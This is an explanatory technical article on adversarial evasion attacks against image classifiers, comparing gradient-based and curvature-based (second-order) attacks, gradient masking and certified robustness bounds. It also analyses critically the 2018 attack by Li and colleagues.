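# Second-order adversarial attacks and certified robustness

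## What are evasion attacks, and what do first-order, second-order and certified mean?

An evasion attack is a change to an input that makes a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output. For example, adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel an image it had labelled correctly. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes evasion, which happens once the model is in use, from poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data or the model. Researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against linear spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found how to use gradients to produce them for neural networks.

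Most evasion attacks since then use the slope of the model's error and are called first-order. A smaller group, called second-order, also use the curvature of the error, or are said to. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the prediction for a given input. A 2018 paper by Bai Li, Changyou Chen, Wenlin Wang and Lawrence Carin presented both an attack described as second-order and a certified bound.

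These attacks mostly assume a white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the model's parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Real attackers often use cruder methods. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing detector that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages the detector had marked uncertain. The phishers had cropped, masked or blurred images without running any optimisation. White-box attacks mainly test how a model performs in the worst case.

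### The attack as an optimisation problem

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters to lower a loss L, a number that is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. An attacker holds the parameters fixed and raises the same number by changing the input. Let x be the input, written as a list of d numbers (for a colour image, three per pixel), and let δ be the perturbation. The attacker's problem is:

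maximise L(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attack succeeds if the model predicts the wrong label, and the loss is a convenient substitute for that goal. The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and the norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Some attacks instead limit the number of coordinates changed, written ℓ0.

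On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, with coordinates scaled to run from 0 to 1. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) uses both for its public leaderboard. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so changing each by 8/255, as the ℓ∞ budget allows, gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm and budget used.

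### The gradient and first-order attacks

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇L(x) or g for short, is a list of d slopes, one per coordinate. It gives a straight-line estimate of what a small perturbation will do:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ

Here gᵀδ is the sum of each slope times the change in its coordinate. An attack that chooses its steps from these slopes is first-order. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each coordinate can move by up to ε regardless of the others, so the best step moves each one by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

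δ = ε · sign(g)

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced this one-step attack as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and explained why such small changes do so much damage. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of n coordinates, with weights of average size m. The sign step then shifts the score by εmn, which grows with the number of coordinates while the change to each one stays at ε. For a linear model, this step is the worst perturbation within the budget. On a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

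A deep network is not linear, so one long step relies on slopes that may have changed by the time the step ends. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step leaves the permitted region, PGD returns the perturbation to the nearest point inside. With α as the step size, the ℓ∞ version is:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ))), where clip cuts each coordinate back to the range from −ε to ε

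The ℓ2 version follows the gradient itself, scaled to unit length:

δ ← Π(δ + α · ∇L(x + δ) / ‖∇L(x + δ)‖₂)

The projection Π leaves δ unchanged if its length is at most ε and otherwise shrinks it to length ε. Despite the "descent" in the method's name, the attacker is trying to increase the loss. Attackers usually start from a random point within the budget and often repeat the attack from several such points.

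PGD's extra steps make it a stronger attack than FGSM. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack. It correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with nearly the same loss, so the researchers conjectured that no attack restricted to gradients will find much better maxima than PGD does. They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist where gradient methods rarely reach, and the conjecture does not cover attackers who use more than gradients.

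### The Hessian and second-order attacks

Slopes change from place to place, and the Hessian H records how. It is a table of d rows and d columns; the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope in coordinate i changes as coordinate j moves. Adding it to the straight-line estimate gives the second-order Taylor expansion:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

The curvature of the loss along a unit vector v is vᵀHv, which is positive when the loss bends upwards along v. The eigenvectors of H are the directions that H only stretches, shrinks or reverses. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the factor by which H scales it, and this factor equals the curvature in that direction. The largest eigenvalue is the greatest curvature in any direction.

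The curvature term matters more over longer steps. In a direction with slope 2 and curvature 10, a step of length 0.1 gains 0.2 from the slope and 0.05 from the curvature, while a step of length 1 gains 2 from the slope and 5 from the curvature. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the sign step under ℓ∞ and the normalised gradient step under ℓ2 come within an error of order ε² of the best possible attack. An attacker who also uses curvature can gain at most that error, which is tiny for a small enough budget.

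Experiments can test whether the usual budgets are small enough for a linear approximation to hold. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being too close to linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this idea on networks made of linear pieces. It found that an image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, with more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one. That counts against the linear explanation, although FGSM often works.

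For a CIFAR-10 image the full Hessian has about 9.4 million entries, and for larger images it soon becomes impractical to store. An attacker can avoid forming it by computing a Hessian-vector product, the result of applying H to one chosen direction v:

Hv ≈ (∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x)) / h, for a small number h

An attack can estimate curvature from two gradients, so the boundary between first-order and second-order attacks is less sharp than their names suggest. PGD also computes gradients at neighbouring points and adjusts its steps when the slope changes, but it does not use the differences between those gradients to estimate curvature.

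### Why some perturbations are dense and others sparse

A dense perturbation changes most or all coordinates a little, and a sparse one changes few. It is tempting to link density with the order of the attack, but a first-order attack can produce either kind. Take an invented input with four coordinates and the gradient (4, −2, 2, 1), and allow a budget of 1 in each norm:

| Norm | Best first-order perturbation | Estimated rise in loss |
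|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (1, −1, 1, 1) | 9 |
| ℓ2 | (0.8, −0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 5 |
| ℓ1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 |

Under ℓ∞ an unused coordinate is wasted budget, so all of them move by the full amount. Under ℓ2 each coordinate moves in proportion to its slope. Under ℓ1 every unit of change costs the same wherever the attacker spends it, and the whole budget goes to the steepest coordinate. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) describes the same three patterns and notes that all of them derive from the gradient alone. (The rises in the last column do not rank the norms by strength, since a budget of 1 permits far more total change under ℓ∞ than under ℓ1.)

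If H has no negative eigenvalues, the second-order estimate is a convex function of δ, so it reaches its maximum over a region with flat faces at one of the corners. Every corner of the ℓ∞ region moves all coordinates by ε, and every corner of the ℓ1 region moves just one. The second-order attacker may therefore pick a different corner from the first-order attacker, but its perturbation is just as dense or sparse.

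Sparse attacks are usually weaker than other kinds. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) reports that an attack that alters a single pixel succeeds around 30% of the time on standard image benchmarks, compared with 100% for leading ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

### Adversarial training and gradient masking

The best-known defence puts the attack inside the training procedure. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training data small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average worst-case loss small:

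minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where y is the correct label of x. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. In practice the defender takes a batch of training images, runs PGD on them against the current parameters, updates the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and repeats this with the next batch. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, and a poor approximation can ruin the result. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large budgets, the networks overfitted to that one attack and showed no resistance to PGD. The protection also depends on the norm: Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited robustness under other measures of distance.

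Other defences appear to work because they make the gradient useless to an attacker, which is called gradient masking. For example, a classifier might first round each pixel to the nearest tenth. Plotted against the value of one pixel, its loss is then a staircase. At 0.54 the pixel rounds to 0.5 and the slope of the loss is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Moving the pixel to 0.56 would round it to 0.6 and raise the loss, so the adversarial example is still a short distance away. An attacker can get past this defence by computing gradients as if the rounding step left the pixel unchanged.

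Masked gradients can also point in a wrong direction or vary at random from one evaluation to the next. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on such effects; their adapted attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one in part. They list several warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
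- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Because of gradient masking, we can't tell from the success rate alone why a second-order attack beats PGD on a model. The attack may have used curvature to find better maxima, or the model's gradients may have been poor and the attack found a way around them.

### Upper and lower bounds on robustness

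True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, so researchers compute upper and lower bounds instead.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 90 of 100 test images when they are not attacked. For a fixed norm and perturbation budget, PGD finds adversarial examples for 40 of those 90, so the model's empirical robust accuracy is 50%. This is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, because another attack under the same norm and budget might succeed on some of the remaining 50.

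A certificate gives a bound from below. For each image it supplies a certified radius, a distance within which it is proven that no perturbation changes the prediction. One way to obtain such a radius is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent class. Suppose that 35 of the 100 images have correct predictions and certified radii at least as large as the budget. The certified accuracy is 35%, and the true robust accuracy lies somewhere between 35% and 50%. (In practice the two figures often belong to different models, because smoothing changes the classifier, and then they do not bracket anything.)

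The remaining 15 images are undecided. A stronger attack might break five of them and reduce the upper bound to 45%, and a sharper proof might certify another four and raise the lower bound to 39%. If the certificate is valid, no attack within the budget can break any of the 35 certified images, whether it uses gradients, curvature or random guessing.

Either bound can be loose. Croce and colleagues report a model that kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its accuracy fell to 7.4% when they reran one of the four, which uses no gradients, with 30 random starts instead of one. They also warn that certificates often understate robustness by a wide margin, especially for models not trained for certification, so an image without a certificate may still be safe.

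## What can curvature tell an attacker that the gradient cannot?

Curvature can reveal directions in which the loss is flat at the starting point but steep a short distance further on. To work out what this is worth, take the second-order expansion of the loss and subtract the constant L(x). What remains is a quadratic model of the attacker's gain:

q(δ) = gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Under an ℓ2 budget, a second-order attacker seeks the δ of length at most ε that maximises q. This is the trust-region problem from numerical optimisation, named for algorithms that rely on a quadratic model only within a limited distance of the point where it was built.

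### The trust-region problem

The model can have more than one local maximum, yet there is an exact test for the best one. Carmon and Duchi (2020), in *First-Order Methods for Nonconvex Quadratic Minimization*, give the test for a minimiser. For an attacker, who maximises, δ is a best perturbation if and only if some number μ satisfies

(μI − H)δ = g

where I is the identity matrix. The number μ must be at least zero and at least the largest eigenvalue of H, and it must be zero if δ leaves part of the budget unused.

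The equation is easiest to read one eigenvector at a time. Let λᵢ be the i-th eigenvalue and γᵢ the component of the gradient along its eigenvector. Wherever μ is greater than λᵢ, the best perturbation has the component

δᵢ = γᵢ / (μ − λᵢ)

A plain gradient step has components proportional to γᵢ. The second-order solution divides each component by μ − λᵢ, which is smallest in the directions where the loss curves upwards most, so the step tilts towards those directions.

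When the gradient is large compared with ε times every curvature, μ is close to ‖g‖₂/ε and far above all the eigenvalues, so the divisors are nearly equal and the tilt is negligible. If the largest eigenvalue λ is positive, no perturbation within the budget gains more than ε‖g‖₂ + ½ε²λ. If H also has no negative eigenvalues, the gradient step gains at least ε‖g‖₂, so an attacker who knows the curvature can improve on it by at most ½ε²λ. For example, with ‖g‖₂ = 10, λ = 4 and ε = 0.1, the gradient step gains at least 1 and no perturbation within the budget gains more than 1.02.

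At the other extreme, the gradient vanishes and only ½δᵀHδ is left. The best direction is then the top eigenvector v, with eigenvalue λ, and the gain is ½ε²λ. This happens by design in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017), which looks for the perturbation that most changes the model's output probabilities, regardless of the correct label. With no perturbation, that change is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient there is also zero. The quadratic model gives v and −v the same gain, but the real loss may not, so *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) tries both signs and keeps the better one.

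### A worked example

Take an input with two coordinates, the gradient g = (0.1, 0), a Hessian with 0 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and a budget of ε = 1. The model is

q(δ) = 0.1δ₁ + 2δ₂²

The gradient points along the first coordinate, and the gradient step (1, 0) gains 0.1. Spending the whole budget on the second coordinate gains 2. The best perturbations are (0.025, ±0.9997), which gain 2.001, about twenty times as much as the gradient step. The test above confirms this with μ = 4. The first component is 0.1/(4 − 0) = 0.025, and the second equation becomes 0 · δ₂ = 0, which holds for any δ₂, so the rest of the budget can go to the second coordinate.

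PGD started at the unperturbed input does no better than the single gradient step. The slope in the second coordinate is 4δ₂, which starts at zero and stays there because δ₂ never changes, so the attack moves along the first axis to (1, 0) and stops.

PGD finds the second direction without computing second derivatives if it starts at (0, 0.01) instead. Each plain gradient step of size α = 0.1 adds 0.1 × 4δ₂ to the second coordinate, which multiplies it by 1.4. After 13 steps, the coordinate has grown from 0.01 to 0.79. The 14th step takes the perturbation outside the ball, and the projection returns it to about (0.125, 0.992), where the gain is 1.98. The usual ℓ2 version of PGD, which scales each gradient to unit length, reaches the edge in 11 steps.

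### How repeated gradient steps use curvature

The same thing happens with any quadratic loss. The gradient at x + δ is g + Hδ, so each step multiplies the component along the i-th eigenvector by 1 + αλᵢ and adds αγᵢ. Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?*, work out the result of m steps from a zero start:

δᵢ = γᵢ · ((1 + αλᵢ)ᵐ − 1) / λᵢ

For a few short steps this is close to αmγᵢ, so the perturbation points roughly along the gradient. As m grows, the component with the largest eigenvalue outgrows the rest and the perturbation turns towards the top eigenvector. The derivation ignores the budget and assumes that the perturbation does not switch any of the network's ReLU units on or off (a ReLU outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one unchanged). Cheng and colleagues report that the formula fitted real perturbations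 well on sixteen networks.

Carmon and Duchi prove that, under mild conditions, PGD with an ℓ2 budget converges to the global solution of the trust-region problem. The exception is when the gradient has no component along the top eigenvector, as in the worked example. A small random change to the gradient term avoids this.

A random starting point can also lead PGD to the best point in the ball, though not in every case. *On globally solving nonconvex trust region subproblem via projected gradient method* (Song, Xia and Zheng, 2022) cites an earlier proof that PGD from the centre of the ball finds the best point when the gradient has a component along the top eigenvector. When the gradient has no such component, PGD from the centre can fail, and in those cases a random start finds a best point with probability one. The paper also gives a two-dimensional example where the gradient does have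 this component but some random starts lead to a saddle point, where following the gradient brings no further improvement although better points exist. An attacker should therefore run PGD from the input itself, which is the centre of the ball, as well as from random points.

These guarantees hold for an exactly quadratic loss and an ℓ2 ball. Under ℓ∞, the most common budget, the permitted region is a box, and maximising a quadratic over a box is much harder. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) compares such a problem to MAXCUT, which asks how to split the nodes of a graph into two groups so that the most links run between them. MAXCUT is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. So under ℓ∞, even an attacker with the complete Hessian may be unable to find the best perturbation in the quadratic model.

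Curvature can also make an attack fail when the gradient is far from zero. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, examined an image classifier trained on one-step adversarial examples. Its gradients had an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for an ordinary model. But the cosine similarity between the perturbations from one-step and multi-step attacks fell from 0.13 to 0.02, so the two attacks pointed in almost unrelated directions. Training had made the loss bend sharply near the data points, and the slope at a data point did not indicate the slope beyond the bend. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this problem by taking a small random step before the gradient step. An attacker may therefore need to escape the curvature around a point, but can do so without knowing the Hessian.

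### Hessian-vector products and power iteration

Using curvature explicitly might still save steps, if it can be computed efficiently enough. The Hessian has 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly 23 billion for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) notes that the time needed to find the eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of inputs.

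Two gradients are enough to approximate a Hessian-vector product without computing the Hessian itself. In the worked example, take v = (0, 1) and h = 0.01. The gradient is (0.1, 0.04) at the shifted point and (0.1, 0) at the original one, and their difference divided by 0.01 is (0, 4), the second column of H. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) points out that automatic differentiation can also compute the product without this approximation, in about the time it takes to compute one gradient.

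The finite-difference version can measure how the gradient varies across the neighbourhood an attacker can reach, whereas the curvature at a single point may reflect only very local features of the loss. For this reason, *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) deliberately uses an h that is not tiny.

Power iteration turns these products into the top eigenvector. It begins with a random direction d and repeats

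d ← Hd / ‖Hd‖₂

Each round multiplies the component of d along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue eventually becomes the largest. Suppose the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, and d starts with a hundred times more weight on the second eigenvector than on the first. After 4 rounds, the first component is larger. Gradient steps of size 0.1 on the same model multiply the two components by 1.4 and 1.1, so they take 20 steps to reverse the same imbalance, though larger steps would take fewer.

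Power iteration ignores the gradient g, so it solves the attacker's problem only when g is negligible. It also fails if the starting direction is exactly perpendicular to the top eigenvector, although a random direction almost never is. Finally, it converges to the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value (Singla and Feizi, 2020, *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*), so if the loss bends most sharply downwards, the attacker gets that direction instead of the one with the greatest upward curvature.

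Researchers now compute such spectra routinely. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) finds the top eigenvectors for inputs with 3,072 coordinates using the Lanczos algorithm, a Krylov method that combines all the matrix-vector products computed so far. A much cruder approximation uses one round of power iteration and treats the gradient at x as zero. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) shows that this reduces the computation to one ordinary gradient at a point near x. Li and colleagues' 2018 attack averages such gradients.

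How much an attacker gains from using the top eigenvector depends on the angle between it and the gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the cosine of this angle on a CIFAR-10 network over 1,000 test images. It averaged 0.43 for the ordinary network and 0.90 after they fine-tuned the network on adversarial examples, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. If no direction curves downwards, a gradient step achieves at least the square of this cosine as a share of the maximum curvature gain, which averages at least 18% for the ordinary network and 81% for the fine-tuned one. Computing curvature explicitly therefore helps an attacker least on adversarially trained models, which are the hardest to break.

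### Why curvature could matter more for dense perturbations

Suppose an attacker under an ℓ∞ budget changes k coordinates, each by +ε or −ε. (The text below calls them pixels for short.) Let sᵢ be the sign of the change to pixel i and gᵢ the slope there. The quadratic model gives a gain of

ε Σ sᵢgᵢ + ½ε² (Σ Hᵢᵢ + Σ sᵢsⱼHᵢⱼ)

where the last sum runs over all ordered pairs of different changed pixels. These cross-terms record how a change to one pixel alters the slope at another. A single changed pixel has none, while 1,000 changed pixels have 999,000. Since the squared length of the perturbation is kε², the whole curvature part is at most ½ε²kλ.

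If every slope is 1, every entry of H is 0.1 and ε is 0.03, changing one pixel gains 0.03 from the slope and 0.000045 from curvature. Changing 1,000 pixels gains 30 from the slopes and 45 from curvature, because the slope term grows in proportion to k, the number of pixels changed, while the curvature term grows in proportion to k².

On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ budget allows perturbations about three and a half times as long, measured in the ℓ2 norm, as the usual ℓ2 budget does. This raises the upper bound on the loss increase from the gradient term by the same factor. The bound for the curvature term rises about twelvefold because it scales with the square of the perturbation's length.

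The linear term still dominates when the slopes are large enough. Raghunathan and colleagues show that under ℓ∞ it contributes up to ε‖g‖₁. Curvature contributes at most ½ε²dλ, where d is the number of inputs. Dividing both by εd shows that curvature makes little difference if the average absolute slope per input is well above ½ελ.

A large curvature gain does not prove that a second-order attack would do better. In the example with 1,000 pixels, all slopes are positive, so the ordinary sign step raises every pixel and also gains from all the cross-terms. Knowing H helps an attacker only if the cross-terms favour a different pattern of signs. The argument also holds only if the top eigenvector is spread over many pixels. If a few pixels account for most of it, changing the rest adds little curvature gain. Under an ℓ2 budget, the curvature gain is at most ½ε²λ, however many pixels the attacker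 changes.

### The Newton step

The best-known second-order method in optimisation is Newton's, and it is easy to assume that a second-order attack must use it. The Newton step goes to the point where the slope of the quadratic model is zero:

g + Hδ = 0, so δ = −H⁻¹g

That point is a maximum only if H is negative definite, meaning the loss curves downwards in every direction. If all the curvatures are positive, it is a minimum, and an attacker who moves there lowers the loss. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle point.

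Reversing the sign to get H⁻¹g does not repair the step. Its component along the i-th eigenvector is γᵢ/λᵢ, so it is longest where the curvature is lowest, whereas the attacker's best perturbation leans towards the highest. Take g = (1, 1), curvatures of 1 and 100 in the two coordinates, and a budget of 1:

| Step, at full length | Perturbation | Gain in the quadratic model |
|---|---|---|
| H⁻¹g | (1.00, 0.01) | 1.5 |
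| Gradient | (0.71, 0.71) | 26.7 |
| Best possible | (0.01, 1.00) | 51.0 |

Using the inverse Hessian makes the attack much weaker than using the plain gradient. If the curvatures are −1 and −100 instead, the Newton step lands on the peak at (1, 0.01), while a gradient step of length 1 overshoots in the second coordinate and lowers the modelled loss by about 24.

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the gradient turns between a training image and its perturbed version. It shows that the gradient turns least along H⁺g, where H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of H, which exists even when H has no inverse. The paper calls this the second-order optimal direction. But if H has no negative eigenvalues, moving along H⁺g keeps the gradient's direction unchanged, and the table shows how far H⁺g can be from the direction that raises the loss most.

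Their use of curvature to choose step length is better supported. Along the direction p = sign(g), a step of size α gains α‖g‖₁ + ½α²pᵀHp. If pᵀHp is negative, the gain peaks at α = ‖g‖₁/(−pᵀHp) and then falls. If it is positive, the best step is the longest the budget allows. Teymourian and colleagues estimate pᵀHp from two gradients that the training already computes. On CIFAR-10, their method chose the longest permitted step in all but a few early batches, so curvature rarely shortened the step. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the method kept adjusting the length. Both results come from networks during this particular training, and ordinary networks may curve more.

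### The Hessian of a ReLU network

Most image classifiers in this literature use ReLU units, so they are piecewise linear. Within one piece, the class scores, or logits, are z = Jx + b, where J is the Jacobian of the logits and has one row of slopes for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into a vector p of class probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where y is the correct class.

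Differentiating this loss with respect to the scores gives p − e_y, where e_y has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Differentiating again gives diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal. The chain rule carries both back to the input:

g = Jᵀ(p − e_y)

H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

For a smooth network, H would have further terms from the curvature of the scores. Here the scores are linear within each piece, so those terms are zero except on the borders between pieces, where the slope jumps. The formula makes exact curvature quick to compute for small problems. On CIFAR-10 the attacker needs only the ten rows of J, which take ten gradient computations. Singla and colleagues needed about 4.2 seconds to decompose the Hessian of a large network with 1,000 classes.

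The entries of Jv are the rates at which the class scores change along a direction v. The curvature vᵀHv is the variance of these rates, with each class weighted by its probability. A variance is never negative, so H is positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. Its rank, the number of non-zero eigenvalues, is below the number of classes because diag(p) − ppᵀ maps any vector of equal entries to zero. On CIFAR-10, at most 9 of the 3,072 eigenvalues are non-zero, so H has no inverse and the Newton step does not exist. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to H makes it invertible, but the step −H⁻¹g then lowers the quadratic model of the loss, which the attacker wants to raise.

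The correct label affects the gradient g but does not appear in the formula for the Hessian H. With two classes, curvature gives the attacker no new direction. Let p₁ be the probability of the wrong class, and let w be the slope of the wrong class's score minus the slope of the correct class's score. Then g = p₁w and H = p₁(1 − p₁)wwᵀ, so the top eigenvector of H lies along the gradient, and H is zero whenever g is zero.

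An attacker can use curvature to find a direction that raises the loss even where the gradient is zero. This can happen with as few as three classes. Suppose the correct class has probability 0.8 and two wrong classes have 0.1 each. Moving the input left raises one wrong class's score and lowers the other's by the same amount, and moving it right does the reverse. The two slopes cancel, so the gradient is zero. The Hessian is nonzero, and its top eigenvector lies along the left-right line, where a move in either direction raises the loss.

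Singla and colleagues prove that when the model is nearly certain, the number of classes is large and the remaining probability is spread evenly, the Hessian H has approximately one non-zero eigenvalue, with an eigenvector nearly parallel to the gradient. The Hessian then gives an attacker little information about direction beyond what the gradient gives. They also compared first-order and second-order maps of the important pixels for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and the maps agreed when the model was confident and differed when it was not. This comparison is weaker evidence than the proof because the second-order maps include a fixed penalty on large changes, which outweighs the small Hessian of a confident model, so the maps would agree even if the eigenvector pointed elsewhere.

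All of this describes the loss inside a single linear piece. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) proves that H is positive semidefinite almost everywhere but notes that the loss as a whole is not convex in the input. The slope can jump up or down at each border between pieces, and H does not include those jumps. A perturbation of ordinary size may cross many borders. A finite difference over a longer distance includes the jumps, but it measures an average change in slope that depends on the chosen h and can be negative even where H has no negative eigenvalues.

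## How does the attack of Li and colleagues work, and is it second-order?

The attack computes ordinary gradients at randomly shifted copies of an input, averages them and takes a step along the average. Li and colleagues derived it as a way to follow the top eigenvector of the Hessian with little computation, but the averaging cancels the term that contains the Hessian. With many samples, the attack is gradient ascent on a smoothed version of the loss. With few samples, the cancellation is incomplete, and the remaining curvature term acts as random noise.

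### One paper becomes two

Li and colleagues released their paper in September 2018 as *Second-Order Adversarial Attack and Certifiable Robustness* and submitted it to the 2019 International Conference on Learning Representations. The paper contained the attack, a certified bound for classifiers that add Gaussian noise to their inputs, and a training method meant to enlarge that bound.

In May 2019, Li and colleagues moved the attack into *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, a short paper for a workshop at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. They kept the certificate in the original paper, which they revised and renamed *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Gaussian Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019). The revised paper no longer lists an attack among its contributions. The NeurIPS conference published the final version later in 2019 as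 *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*. The 2018 version and the workshop paper derive the attack in the same way.

### The derivation

Li and colleagues describe the solution of adversarial training as a saddle point, where the gradient with respect to the input ideally vanishes. They argue that in practice, training often flattens the loss around natural images, which leaves PGD with little gradient to follow.

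Models trained on one-step attacks can resist those attacks but remain vulnerable to stronger ones. Tramèr and colleagues called this a degenerate global minimum and proposed training on multi-step attacks as one remedy. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* argues that models trained on multi-step attacks have the same problem.

With a zero gradient at x, the best direction under an ℓ2 budget is the top eigenvector of H. Li and colleagues estimate it with one round of power iteration from a random unit vector d, using a finite difference over a distance ξ:

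Hd ≈ (∇L(x + ξd) − ∇L(x)) / ξ ≈ ∇L(x + ξd) / ξ

The second step drops ∇L(x) because the derivation assumes it is zero. Dividing by ξ changes only the length, so the estimated eigenvector is the gradient at the shifted point, scaled to unit length.

This estimate depends on which d the attacker happened to draw. To reduce the variance, Li and colleagues replace the single gradient with an average:

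ḡ = E[∇L(x + d)], with d drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here E is the average over all draws, and N(0, σ²I) means that each coordinate of d is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Li and colleagues note that choosing σ is equivalent to choosing ξ. The two are on different scales, though, because in D coordinates the length of d is close to σ√D. For a 28 by 28 pixel image, σ = 0.1 corresponds to a distance of about 2.8.

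### The algorithm and its cost

In practice an attacker estimates the average from n samples. For an ℓ2 budget the attack is:

1. Start with a perturbation δ, for example zero.
2. Draw n Gaussian shifts d₁, …, dₙ.
3. Compute the gradient ∇L(x + δ + dᵢ) for each shift, and average the n gradients to get ḡ.
4. Update δ ← Π(δ + α · ḡ / ‖ḡ‖₂), with the same step size α and projection Π as in ℓ2 PGD.
5. Return to step 2 with fresh shifts, for T steps in all.

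With σ = 0, the attack is ordinary ℓ2 PGD. The shifted points may lie outside the budget, because the attacker just computes gradients there and the projection applies only to δ.

With n samples per step and T steps, the attack needs nT gradients, compared with T for PGD. Five steps with twenty samples each therefore take as many gradients as 100 steps of PGD. Neither version of the paper gives the σ, sample count or step size used for the attack, so readers cannot work out how much more computation it used than the PGD runs it is compared with.

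### Does the gradient vanish?

The derivation expands around the input the attacker starts from and requires the gradient to be zero there. The saddle-point argument does not establish this, because it concerns the worst perturbed input. Even there, the gradient has to be zero only if the point lies strictly inside the budget. If that perturbation uses the whole budget, the gradient can point straight outwards with any length. For a quadratic loss, the trust-region condition shows this when rearranged as g + Hδ = μδ, where the left side is the gradient at the perturbed point.

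*On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* offers measurements as well. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, it plots the average gradient length during an attack. Under PGD, the gradients were much shorter for a model trained with TRADES than for an ordinary model. (TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the predictions for clean and perturbed images.)

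The importance of curvature depends on how large the curvature multiplied by the distance moved is relative to the gradient, so a small gradient alone does not make curvature important. For a ReLU network with a softmax output, the gradient and the curvature shrink together as the model becomes more confident. If its probability for the correct class rises from 99% to 99.9%, with the slopes of the scores and the relative odds of the wrong classes unchanged, the gradient and the Hessian both become about ten times smaller, so their ratio barely changes.

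The same plot shows larger gradients when the new attack replaced PGD on the TRADES model. Li and colleagues credit the attack with "correctly finding the steepest direction", but the steepest direction at any point is the gradient itself. Larger gradients along the path mean that the attack reached points where the loss is steeper, and noise could have moved it there as easily as an eigenvector.

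Dropping ∇L(x) from the finite difference is also harder to justify here than in the work that inspired it. Miyato and colleagues apply the power method to the change in the model's outputs, whose gradient is zero at the unperturbed input. They use a plain gradient step for losses computed from the correct label, which is the kind of loss Li and colleagues attack. If the gradient of such a loss is not zero, the shortcut returns approximately ∇L(x) + ξHd, so the gradient dominates when ξ is small. For example, if the gradient has norm 0.1 and the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is 4, ξ must exceed 0.025 for the curvature term to be larger, even when d lies along the top eigenvector.

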